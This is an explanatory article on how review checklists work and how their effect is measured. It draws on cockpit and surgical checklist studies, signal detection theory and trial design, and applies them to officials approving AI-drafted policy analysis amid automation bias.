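# Review checklists and structured review protocols: what they catch, and what they can do for people approving AI-drafted analysis

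## What review checklists do and how their effect is measured

A checklist is a fixed list of items that a person must do, confirm or answer before going on. Pilots run through one before take-off, and surgical teams do so before the first cut. Auditors, doctors, intelligence analysts and journal editors have their own. In government departments and companies, the checklist is often a form attached to a document and filled in by the approver, who did not write the document but whose signature releases it.

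A deputy director might have ninety minutes to review a sixty-page analysis of a proposed change to hospital funding before it is due at the minister's office. An AI system drafted it overnight and an analyst tidied it. It comes with a form of twelve boxes, including "figures verified" and "alternatives considered". She doesn't have nearly enough time to redo the analysis or open every source, but she can tick all the boxes in two minutes. Whether the document improves depends on how she uses the other eighty-eight minutes, which the completed form doesn't show.

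So the form is only part of what matters. The rest is in the review protocol, which sets out who checks a piece of work and when, what questions they must answer, and what they must record.

Reviewers of machine-written drafts also risk automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people both to overlook problems the system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice it gives.

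Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to deliver them in a way that enables human overseers to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty falls on the provider, while the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. An approver's employer therefore can't assume that the supplier has dealt with the bias. A ticked box that reads "I am aware of automation bias" shows at most that the approver is aware of it, not that they checked the analysis.

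### Four jobs for a list

Checklists that look alike can serve different purposes. *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Checklists*, by Higgins and Boorman of Boeing (2016), sorts them by occasion into procedural lists for long or critical tasks that people rarely perform, preparation lists for tasks like packing for a trip, problem-solving lists for tracing a fault, and prevention lists for work where a slip could kill someone or destroy property. That scheme suits a laboratory or a flight line, but for a person reviewing someone else's text, it is more useful to sort checklists by the kind of mistake they could catch.

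Some checklists help people remember steps that everyone already agrees on, such as setting an aircraft's flaps for take-off. In a document review, an equivalent item is "recompute the totals in the summary table". Like the flap setting, it has a definite right answer, and a second person can check it.

Other lists prompt a second look at a judgement. A doctor may take every step correctly and still settle on the wrong diagnosis, so these lists include items such as "what else could this be?" Unlike the position of a lever, the answer can't be checked by looking. The item can only prompt the doctor to reconsider, which can correct a wrong diagnosis or replace a right one with a wrong one.

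A checklist can also help a reviewer find missing content by listing what documents of that type must contain, such as the sample size or the assumptions behind a forecast. This is useful because readers are bad at noticing omissions, since nothing on the page draws attention to them. However, a reviewer who checks only that each item is present can still pass a false statement.

The remaining job is to organise argument against a draft. Here the items are stages of a procedure in which someone must attack the conclusion, or imagine that the recommended policy has failed and explain why. The procedure produces objections, which somebody then has to weigh.

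A form causes problems when it confuses one job with another, such as treating a judgement as a known step. Considering alternatives takes judgement, but if the form has a tick-box for "Alternatives considered", the deputy director can truthfully tick it as soon as she has seen a paragraph headed "Alternatives". An AI system will produce that paragraph whether or not the conclusion is sound. Whatever its job, a list can only point to errors that one of its items describes. Its coverage is the share of actual errors that its items describe.

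### Read-do and do-confirm

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a report for NASA, describes how airlines practise the two main ways of working through a list of known steps.

With a read-do list (also called a "do-list"), the crew sets up the aircraft by following the card line by line. One pilot calls an item, and the other sets the control and announces its new state. With a do-confirm list (also called "challenge-response"), the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory and habit, then use the card to verify the critical items. One pilot reads an item aloud, both check the control, and the other pilot calls out the state they have verified.

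Do-confirm gives a crew more chances to catch a slip than read-do. It has two layers of protection, which Degani and Wiener call configuration redundancy (the list backs up work the crew has already done) and mutual redundancy (the pilots supervise each other). Read-do lacks configuration redundancy because the crew goes through the task only once, following the list. If something interrupts the sequence, a skipped item can easily go unnoticed.

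Higgins and Boorman recommend read-do for long, complex or critical tasks that people perform only occasionally. People have no settled routine for such tasks, so they would have nothing to confirm with a do-confirm checklist. Many airlines combine the two methods, typically using do-confirm as the main one and read-do for a few phases such as engine start.

The deputy director's form looks like a do-confirm list, since she ticks the boxes after the work is finished. But in the cockpit, confirming means that two people look at the lever, and ticking "figures verified" is a comparable check only if somebody looks at the figures again. Suppose she ticks the box because the analyst told her he had checked, and the analyst had assumed that the AI system copied the numbers correctly. The form then records the figures as verified although nobody has checked them. A read-do item for the same purpose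 might be: "Open the source for each of the three largest figures and write down the page where it appears." This takes perhaps fifteen minutes and is hard to fill in without opening the sources.

### What to count

Completion is the easiest thing to measure. Recorded compliance is how often the list is marked complete, while observed compliance is how often an observer sees people carry out the items. The two can differ a great deal. Degani and Wiener include quality control over pilots by management and regulators among the objectives of a cockpit checklist, so completion matters to the people in charge. That is a fair purpose, but it is separate from catching errors, and a list can serve it without catching any.

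The measures furthest from the review itself are final outcomes, such as deaths after surgery, crashes, or, in the deputy director's case, a funding formula that closes the wrong hospitals. These outcomes matter most, but they are rare, arrive late, and have many causes besides the review, so a researcher needs a very large number of cases to see a checklist's effect on them. Outcomes are even harder to use for analytical documents, because a decision can turn out well or badly whatever the quality of the analysis behind it.

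The most informative measure for a reviewer is the detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds. It falls between measures of checklist completion and measures of outcomes. Computing it requires knowing how many errors the text contains, so researchers often plant known errors.

A detection rate means little alone, because a reviewer who flags every sentence finds all the errors. Measuring a reviewer's performance also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items wrongly flagged, and a way to combine the two rates.

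### Suspicion and discernment

Signal detection theory offers one way to measure a checklist's effect. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list industrial inspection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among its later uses. Applied to a document, the theory is that every statement leaves the reviewer with some doubt, and the reviewer flags those whose doubt exceeds a threshold. Wrong statements raise more doubt on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap.

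A list can change the reviewer's performance in two ways. It can lower the threshold, so that she flags more of everything. Or it can pull the two ranges apart, so that wrong statements stand out better. Only the second is an improvement in discrimination, meaning how well she tells errors from sound items apart from any general readiness to flag. The usual measure of it is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two ranges in standard deviations:

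d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, higher proportions give positive numbers, and lower ones give negative numbers. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell errors from sound statements. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, a detection rate of about 93% with a false-alarm rate of about 31% gives a d′ of 2.

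In a hypothetical example, a document contains 100 statements, 10 of which are wrong. The same reviewer checks it in two alternative scenarios, one without a checklist and one with a checklist.

| Invented figures | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements flagged | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sound statements flagged | 5 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.6% | 20% |
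| Share of flags that are right | 44% | 25% |
| d′ | about 1.34 | about 1.1 |

The list raised the detection rate by half, but d′ fell from −0.25 − (−1.59) = 1.34 to 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. The list made the reviewer more suspicious but worse at telling errors from sound work, which the detection rate alone would not show.

With the checklist, the reviewer raised 18 false alarms. Had her discrimination stayed at 1.34 while she flagged more readily, she would have reached the same 60% with 12 or 13. Telling her to be more suspicious, without giving her a checklist, would therefore have worked better, provided it didn't change her discrimination.

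The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate rises from 34 to 40 points here, which wrongly suggests that discernment improved. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this "corrected" score, like the raw detection rate, depends on both discernment and readiness to flag.

Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile. If a missed error could close a hospital and a false alarm takes five minutes to clear, catching two more errors may be well worth thirteen more false alarms. Once radiologists understood that differing thresholds partly explained why they disagreed, they were told to look at all the images with a low threshold first, then go back over the suspicious ones with a high one. The deputy director, however, has only ninety minutes, and clearing 24 flags at five minutes each would take two hours.

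The measure separates discernment from suspicion cleanly only if doubt follows a bell curve for both wrong and sound statements, with the same spread in each. To test this, reviewers must rate how sure they are of each statement, because simple flag-or-pass data can't show whether it holds. The formula also fails when a reviewer finds every error or raises no false alarms, since z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of wrong statements and the number of sound ones, before computing the rates. Missing content is harder to score because it can't be counted as a statement, so the researcher has to count required items instead.

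### Comparing with and without

The parallel world in the example shows what would have happened without the form, which a real study has to estimate through its design. Suppose the department introduces its form in March, and reviewers miss fewer errors in April than they did in February. This uncontrolled before-and-after comparison assumes that the form caused the whole difference. *How to study improvement interventions* (Portela, Pronovost and colleagues, 2015) identifies its main weakness as ignoring trends already under way. The department may have switched to a better AI model in March, or hired a fact-checker. Reviewers may also have missed fewer errors in April simply because February was unusually bad. Organisations tend to introduce a new form after an embarrassing failure, and an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever anybody does, an effect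 that statisticians call regression to the mean.

A randomised trial deals with both problems. It assigns the checklist to reviewers at random, so apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in whether they have the checklist, and the trend and the bad month affect both groups alike. Randomisation also balances influences that nobody has thought of, which statistical adjustment cannot guarantee.

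In a trial of a checklist, a reviewer who has the list may show it to a colleague in the control group, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Researchers therefore often randomise whole offices or hospitals (a cluster randomised trial), but this requires a larger sample. In a stepped-wedge trial, sites get the list one after another until all of them have it, which makes it easier to persuade managers to take part. Teams also tend to revise a list as they learn from it, whereas trial methods mostly rely on the intervention staying the same.

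When a trial isn't feasible, it can help to compare the results with those from a similar site that doesn't use the list. It can also help to take measurements over a long period before and after the change, because they will show whether a trend began earlier. Portela and colleagues also recommend studying how people carried out the change in practice. Otherwise, a disappointing result could mean either that the list doesn't work or that nobody used it.

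Chance affects the results of even a perfectly designed study, and the confidence interval shows how much. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. In practice, readers can treat it as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose a trial found the invented detection rates, 40% and 60%, with only ten errors in each group. If each error is treated as an independent test, the interval for the difference would run from about 21 percentage points worse with the list to about 53 points better, so the list could be harmful or very helpful. With a thousand errors in each group, the same rates would give an interval of roughly 16 to 24 points better.

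An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't prove that a checklist has no effect. A wide interval means the study was too small to tell, while a narrow one close to zero rules out a large benefit, which is a much stronger finding. Summaries that report both as "no significant effect" hide this difference.

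## Making sure known steps are done: cockpit checklists

Airline pilots run through a short checklist at each stage of a flight, including engine start, taxi, approach and landing. Most of these are do-confirm lists. One pilot flies the aircraft, while the other, the monitoring pilot, watches the instruments and usually reads out the items.

At one airline, the flying pilot calls for the "In-range" checklist during the descent. The monitoring pilot first works across the panels from memory, in a fixed order that pilots call a flow. She turns on the seat-belt sign, checks the cabin pressurisation and scans the flight instruments for failure flags. She then runs the checklist, which covers the seat-belt sign and the pressurisation but not the instrument scan. Both pilots take part in the landing checklist. She reads "landing gear", the flying pilot looks at three green lights and answers "down,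 three green", and she checks the lights too. After the last item she announces that the list is complete, so both pilots know they can turn to something else.

A pilot who skips the flow and goes straight to the checklist card will not scan for failure flags, even if they answer every line correctly.

### The crash of 1935

Popular histories trace the checklist to 30 October 1935, when a prototype bomber, the Boeing Model 299, crashed just after take-off at Wright Field in Ohio. The crew had not released a lock that keeps the control surfaces from moving while the aircraft is on the ground. Army pilots then wrote checklists for the bomber, which became the B-17.

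The crash and its cause are well documented, but checklists existed before it. Degani and Wiener cite US Air Service checklists from 1920, which included the advice "do not trust any altitude instrument". Popular accounts also credit the new lists with the bomber's later safety record, but that record has no comparison group, and the pilots were gaining experience with the aircraft at the same time.

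### What observers saw in the cockpit

*Cockpit Checklists*, a 1993 article by Degani and Wiener, draws on their NASA research into how checklists go wrong. They rode behind 42 crews of one US airline on 72 flights, about 140 hours in all. The crews did not know what the observers were studying, and the observers took no notes during the flights. Degani and Wiener also interviewed fifteen pilots from seven airlines and searched three accident and incident databases. They did not try to estimate how often checklists go wrong.

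Some pilots recited the list from memory. At night, a few took the card out but left the light off, and others touched the card without picking it up. In busy phases such as the approach, the flying pilot often gave the correct answer as soon as he heard the item, without looking at the control. Some monitoring pilots kept their eyes on the card and did not cross-check. When both happened, the checklist sounded perfect although neither pilot had checked anything. In other crews, one pilot called several items at once and the other answered them in a batch.

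Interruptions caused another kind of failure. A pilot who puts off an item on a paper card gets no reminder to return to it. One crew at Denver noticed during the preflight checklist that nobody had fuelled the aircraft yet, put the item off and finished the rest. About ten minutes after take-off, they discovered that it still had not been fuelled and turned back. The pilot who reported this said that fuel arrived after the preflight list in about three-quarters of the airline's departures from Denver, so crews there routinely had to rely on memory.

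*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports how often airline crews departed from written procedure. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure he could see, however small. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight, of which 194 involved checklists.

| Departure from checklist procedure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Using the card to do the steps instead of to confirm them | 48 |
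| Answering without looking, before looking, or incorrectly | 43 |
| Omitting an item, shortening or misstating an answer, or not calling the list complete | 42 |
| Starting the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Reciting the list from memory | 17 |
| Failing to call for the list | 13 |

One airline's ten checklists contained 197 items, and a pilot could go wrong in several ways on each. Dismukes and Berman therefore estimated that pilots erred on well under 1% of their opportunities to do so. In a subsample of 31 flights, 89% of the departures from procedure had no visible result beyond weakening a safeguard.

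The researchers were more troubled that only 18% of the slips were corrected. Of the 62 errors in setting up the aircraft's systems, the kind that checklists are meant to catch, 32 were corrected. That is the closest the study comes to a detection rate, but it includes catches made without a checklist and leaves out any errors that Berman missed. He was the only observer on each flight and judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads. The crews also knew he was watching, which may have made them more careful.

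Captains who were monitoring corrected 27.9% of the first officer's slips, but first officers in the same role corrected only 12.1% of the captain's. The study could not establish whether first officers noticed fewer slips or kept quiet about them. Either possibility should worry an organisation that relies on junior staff to check a senior official's work.

Dismukes and Berman offer explanations, which they call somewhat speculative, for why pilots answer without looking. A pilot who remembers setting a switch a minute ago may be remembering an earlier flight. A pilot who does look may see the expected setting instead of the actual one, because the setting is almost always right. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said this had happened to them. Careless checking also has few consequences, so nothing alerts pilots that their habits have slipped. An approver whose AI drafts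 are usually accurate faces the same problem, since most of the items she ticks without checking will be correct.

### Take-offs without flaps

At take-off, an airliner needs extra lift from its flaps and slats, which extend from the rear and front edges of the wings. On 16 August 1987, Northwest Flight 255 took off from Detroit with both retracted. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) reconstructs what happened in the cockpit.

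The airline let first officers extend the flaps without telling the captain once the aircraft had cleared the parking area. The backup was the first item on the taxi checklist, which required both pilots to check the flaps and slats and confirm them aloud.

As the aircraft began to taxi, the first officer had to listen to a recorded airport broadcast and write it down. The airport had just switched to a shorter runway, and the captain asked whether they could use it. The first officer looked up the weight limits in a manual. Meanwhile, the captain missed a turn, and a controller gave them a new route.

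Northwest crews usually finished the taxi checklist within the first minute or two of taxiing. By the time the interruptions ended, the aircraft was well past that point. The investigators believe both pilots thought they had already run the checklist. The captain was supposed to call for each checklist, with the first officer prompting him if he forgot. On this flight the first officer had been starting the lists himself, so when he became distracted, nobody reminded him.

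At the start of the take-off roll, the automatic throttle would not engage because the crew had missed another setting on the same checklist. They fixed this and kept going. An automatic warning about the flaps should have sounded, but it had no electrical power. The investigators could not establish why, though an open circuit breaker was one possibility. The pilots had covered the circuit breakers on an earlier checklist, but the first officer spent no more than two seconds on two breaker panels. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

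The crew of Delta Flight 1141 ran the checklist before their aircraft crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988. According to Degani and Wiener, the cockpit recording includes the challenge "flaps" and the reply "fifteen, fifteen, green light". Judged by the recording alone, the crew seemed to have completed the item, but the reply came in less than a second, too quickly for a proper look, and the flaps were not extended.

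Repeating a check gives limited protection when the same people do it each time and expect the same answer. Spanair Flight 5022 crashed at Madrid in 2008 after the crew failed to extend the flaps and slats, then missed the error on three successive checklists. Spanish investigators described the last visual check as "not a real check", according to findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

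### When the machine marks an item done

Unlike a paper card, an electronic checklist can keep track of skipped items. Degani and Wiener describe two early experiments. In 1980, Rouse and Rouse found that a computer display that dimmed completed items reduced both errors and completion time compared with paper. In a flight simulator two years later, they and Hammer tested a system that could also sense the state of the aircraft. It reduced errors too, but pilots took longer than with paper.

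Once a computer can sense the position of the flaps, designers have to decide whether the pilot must still confirm it. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared two electronic designs in a NASA simulator, with a paper checklist as the control. One design required the crew to acknowledge every item, and the other marked completed items automatically. Twelve crews took part, enough to study how pilots use a design but too few to measure rare errors. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied crew decisions in a simulator and caution in *Electronic Checklists* that such lists may solve some problems and create others.

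Pilots may trust automation too much, and there are hints of this on ordinary flights. At the airlines Berman observed, a pilot had to call out "1,000 feet to go" shortly before the aircraft levelled off, at about the same moment that an automatic chime sounded. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed the call about a third of the time, often speaking only after the chime. They suspect that pilots had come to rely on the chime, though the call is also hard to make on time because the window lasts only a few seconds. The chime cannot fully replace the call, because it may not sound if someone has set the automation incorrectly.

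Airlines have disagreed about how far to rely on such systems. Boeing left items off its 757 checklist if the aircraft's computer already monitored them. One airline's 757 checklist had 13 items between engine start and take-off, and another's had 50. Opponents of the shorter list pointed out that the automatic take-off warnings failed on both Northwest 255 and Delta 1141. An office faces a similar choice when software marks the citations in a draft as verified.

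### Why pilots trust their lists

There is little controlled evidence that checklists prevent airline accidents. US regulations require airlines to provide checklists and crews to follow them, so a trial can't include a control group that flies passengers without them. Accidents are also too rare for a small trial to detect an effect.

Accident records can fill only part of the gap. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it. These figures show that checklists can fail, but not how many accidents they have prevented, because accident records leave out flights that land safely. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, used two decades of accidents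 to estimate the benefit of electronic lists. Boorman was a Boeing employee, and his retrospective estimate depends on judging what crews would have done with a different list.

The case for cockpit checklists therefore rests largely on how they work. They have caught errors, as on one of Berman's flights, when the approach checklist helped the crew notice in time that the captain had forgotten to tune a navigation radio. A good cockpit list also suits the method because it has few items, they stay much the same from flight to flight, and each concerns a physical control or instrument that a pilot can check at a glance. Lists that depart from this pattern work less well. One airline's DC-9 checklists had 81 items between engine start and take-off, and its pilots told Degani and Wiener that checklist discipline was poor.

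A policy document lacks most of these advantages. The deputy director's sixty-page analysis may contain hundreds of claims. A mistake in any of them could matter, and few can be checked at a glance. To verify a figure, she has to open the source and perhaps repeat a calculation, and no instrument shows whether a forecast of hospital savings is sound. The items to check also change with the subject and the AI model. A list written for hospital funding may miss the main risks in next month's paper on water prices, and a new model may make different mistakes from the old one.

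Some parts of the document do resemble cockpit items. A reviewer can answer yes or no to whether the totals in a table match the rows, whether the annexes are attached, and whether the version awaiting signature is the one the analyst checked. A short do-confirm list suits these items, provided somebody actually checks them.

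## Checklists in the operating theatre: why large studies disagree

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a 19-item checklist for operating theatres worldwide. Most of it is do-confirm, meaning the team stops and confirms aloud things that somebody should already have done. Surgery, unlike aviation, has a large and steady number of bad outcomes for researchers to count. Their studies now cover millions of operations, but surgeons still disagree about whether the checklist saves lives.

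### Three pauses

The team goes through the list in three pauses. At "sign in", before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the procedure, the consent and the mark on the skin showing where to cut. They check that the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also make sure everyone knows about any allergies and the room is ready for a difficult airway or heavy bleeding.

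"Time out" comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient and the site again. The surgeon describes the critical steps and expected blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns. Someone confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display. At "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse reads out the name of the operation as recorded, confirms the needle and sponge counts and checks the label on any specimen. The team then discusses what the patient will need in recovery.

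Some of these items remind staff of known steps, like the flaps item on a taxi checklist. Others share information within the team. A surgeon may expect heavy bleeding when the nurse who would fetch the blood doesn't know this. The introductions also have a practical purpose, because a junior nurse who has already spoken once may find it easier to speak again when she sees something wrong. Lifebox's *Checking In on the Checklist* describes the list as a way to empower staff as well as promote teamwork. Reluctance to speak up is one possible reason why the first officers Berman observed corrected so few of their captains' slips.

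### Eight hospitals, then a province

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals that adopted the checklist, from Seattle and London to Manila and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. Between the two periods, the researchers told local leaders where care was falling short, and the hospitals trained their staff with lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

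If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap in deaths that large about three times in a thousand. The percentages amount to just under 60 deaths before the checklist and a little over 30 after. The best-known result in the field is therefore a difference of fewer than 30 deaths, and it comes from a before-and-after study with no comparison hospitals.

Britain's National Health Service nevertheless began a national programme within weeks, and Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) treated the change in Ontario as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, it compared a three-month period ending three months before the checklist was introduced with another starting three months after. There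 were 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second.

After adjustment for differences between the patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower with the checklist to 3% higher. That rules out a reduction of anywhere near half, but it is consistent with a fall of 10 or 15%, which would be well worthwhile for an intervention that takes a few minutes.

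### The quarrel over Ontario

Taylor, Leitch and colleagues (2014) objected at once in *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, arguing that Urbach and colleagues had looked too early, before hospitals had learned to use the list properly. Several of them had a stake in the list, including two leaders of the Toronto part of the eight-hospital study and an official who worked on Scotland's programme. But Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, and Haynes and colleagues had resumed collecting data in the first week of use. If the list could halve deaths that quickly in eight hospitals, a slow start is a weak explanation for Ontario's results.

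A better objection is that surgical teams may not have used the list. Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010, but Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody audited the figures. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, where some surgeons needed repeated reminders to take the exercise seriously. The Ontario result may therefore reflect the effect of ordering hospitals to use a checklist more than the effect of using one. Nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province required no formal team training. WHO's implementation manual (2009) lists coaching and ongoing feedback among the requirements for successful adoption.

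Taylor and colleagues also worried that the many low-risk operations had hidden a benefit for sicker patients, since about 61% of the Ontario operations were day cases. But the results were similar for higher-risk surgery. Deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58% after inpatient surgery and from 4.51% to 4.12% after emergency surgery. These are relative falls of about 8% and 9%, and neither was statistically significant.

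Another of their arguments used the Ontario figures. In one analysis the fall in deaths had a P value of 0.07, from which they concluded, "with a 93% confidence level", that 70 people had died because the checklist was not used. That misreads the P value, which means that if the death rate had not really changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. It doesn't give a 93% probability that the gap is real, let alone that the checklist caused it.

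In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and his co-authors replied that few critics had considered the simplest explanation, that the list does little. North American hospitals had required several of its items for years. A halving of deaths was also more than the items combined were expected to achieve, and more than earlier estimates of what even perfect care could prevent.

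They also raised a selection problem. Teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only completed checklists drops many of the deaths from its "after" group. At one Dutch hospital, patients whose teams completed the list had less than half the odds of dying that patients had before its introduction, while patients whose teams skipped it had odds about 57% higher than before. Skipping the list could hardly have made surgery more dangerous than it was before the list existed, so those cases were probably riskier to begin with.

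Publication adds another bias. Thousands of hospitals have adopted the checklist, so some will see better results by luck, and those hospitals are the most likely to publish. In Ontario, six of 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among that many hospitals. If only the six with fewer complications had published, the checklist would have looked very effective.

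Taylor and colleagues unintentionally give an example. A head of surgery told one of them that his hospitals had recorded four wrong-sided operations in the year before the checklist and none in the year after. He asked whether he should report this, and was advised to carry on and consider publishing if the number was still zero.

By 2019 the two sides were closer than the title of their BMJ debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, suggested. David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that it was, but they wanted hospitals to keep using the list to help teamwork and staff morale. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had both co-written the eight-hospital study, disagreed that it was hyped. They accepted, though, that studies may partly pick out teams already capable of improving, and that the effect of the list is hard to separate from that of the training that comes with it.

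Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a disappointing result. Poor implementation is sometimes the right explanation, but it can also be used to dismiss any evidence against the checklist. It is only convincing when somebody has measured how well teams used the checklist, independently of whether their patients survived.

### Steps done

Haynes and colleagues recorded six safety steps before and after the list arrived.

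| Safety step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the airway | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Using a pulse oximeter | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Placing enough drips when expecting heavy bleeding | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| Giving antibiotics at the right time | 56.1% | 82.6% |
| Confirming the patient and site aloud | 54.4% | 92.3% |
| Counting the sponges | 84.6% | 94.6% |
| All six | 34.2% | 56.7% |

Every figure rose, though the small rise for the drips could easily be due to chance. The figures need some caution because clinical teams filled in the data sheets themselves for nearly two-thirds of patients. The jump in spoken confirmations is also almost true by definition, because saying them is part of using the list.

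The antibiotic results are more informative. At one hospital in a poorer country, timely use rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6% of patients. Other research had already shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent such infections, so this checklist item can be linked to better patient health. The checklist exposed common delays in giving antibiotics on the wards, and three of the eight hospitals had to start giving them in the operating theatre instead.

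At another hospital, in a rich country, staff completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. This drop is harder to explain. Better communication might account for it, but so might an unrelated change or the Hawthorne effect, in which people work harder because they are being observed. Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room. That is only partial evidence against a Hawthorne effect, because everyone at the hospital could know that a study was under way.

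The clearest evidence that checklists reduce missed steps comes from a simulation study in which 17 operating-room teams handled 106 staged surgical crises. Each team was randomly assigned to handle half of its scenarios with checklists written for such crises and the other half from memory. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Because each team worked under both conditions, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result.

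Unlike the WHO checklist, these crisis lists guide people through rare emergencies, where a read-do list fits naturally. The simulator experiment also measured completed steps rather than survival, and the teams almost certainly knew what the researchers were testing. Still, together with the rise in antibiotic use, the experiment is good evidence that a list helps people do things they know about but would otherwise forget. An item like "recompute the totals" could help the deputy director's office in the same way, if the office makes time for someone to do it.

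### Teamwork

There is less evidence on teamwork, partly because it is harder to measure than a step such as counting sponges. Haynes and colleagues required introductions and briefings at every site but could not measure how often teams held them.

South Carolina tried harder to change how teams behaved. Every hospital in the state could join a voluntary twelve-step programme. The Harvard Gazette reports that staff adapted the list to local needs and tested it on a small scale, and that observers coached them on using it. Haynes and Gawande cite improvements of 12% in communication and 3% in coordination at the hospitals that completed the programme, and say that deaths fell more where teamwork had improved more. The ratings came from surveys of operating-room staff, who may have rated their teamwork more kindly after spending months on a programme to improve it. Hospitals that were getting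 better in general may also have had both better teamwork and fewer deaths.

In their Norwegian study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues expected the checklist to improve the safety climate, meaning staff's shared attitudes to safety. It didn't improve during the study, though teams said they felt better able to handle complex situations with the checklist. The review *Use of the Hospital Survey of Patient Safety Culture in Norwegian Hospitals* reports that scores for teamwork and management support at the main hospital rose between 2009 and 2017. By then the hospital had also been running a broader safety programme, so the rise can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

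It is reasonable to conclude that the checklist can get people talking and that staff often think this helps. Nobody has shown that reading the items aloud is enough to make a nurse interrupt a surgeon. In an office, the nearest equivalent of the surgical time out might be a five-minute talk in which the deputy director asks the analyst which figure he trusts least. Unlike a surgeon, who knows what worries him about the operation, an analyst who has only tidied an AI system's draft may not know where it is weak.

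### Complications and deaths

Haugen and colleagues ran the randomised trial that critics had been asking for, a stepped-wedge trial in two hospitals. They drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties would adopt the checklist. No specialty used it for the first three months. Then one started every three or four weeks until all five were using it, and none stopped. In the middle of the study, some specialties were using the checklist while others were not, which helps separate its effect from anything else that changed across both hospitals at the same time.

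In the trial by Haugen and colleagues, 19.9% of operations led to a complication before the checklist was introduced. Afterwards, the figure was 11.5% where teams completed all three parts. Urbach and Dimick criticised the trial for leaving out patients whose teams had not complied. This matters less because Haugen and colleagues also report the figure with those patients included, 12.4%. They kept ward staff and outcome assessors unaware of which group each patient was in, but theatre staff knew when they were using the checklist because they read it out.

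The trial's weak point is that it randomised only five units. Orthopaedics started using the list first, so it supplied 33% of the operations without the list and 55% of those with it, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After adjustment for specialty, urgency, the patients' health and the passage of time, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the list. General surgery was the only one of the five specialties that showed no significant improvement.

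The trial was too small to show whether the checklist reduced deaths. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the confidence interval ranges from a slight increase to a fall of about four-fifths. Nearly all the improvement came from the smaller hospital, where the rate fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. At the larger one, it fell from 1.4% to 1.3%.

A Dutch checklist called SURPASS follows patients through the whole of their surgical care, including medication and the instructions given after the operation. It covers much more than the WHO checklist because more than half of surgical errors happen outside the operating theatre. In six hospitals that adopted it, complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, while outcomes at five comparison hospitals did not change. A general trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the hospitals were not randomised, so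 the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result is also stronger evidence for a large safety system than for the WHO checklist's 19 items.

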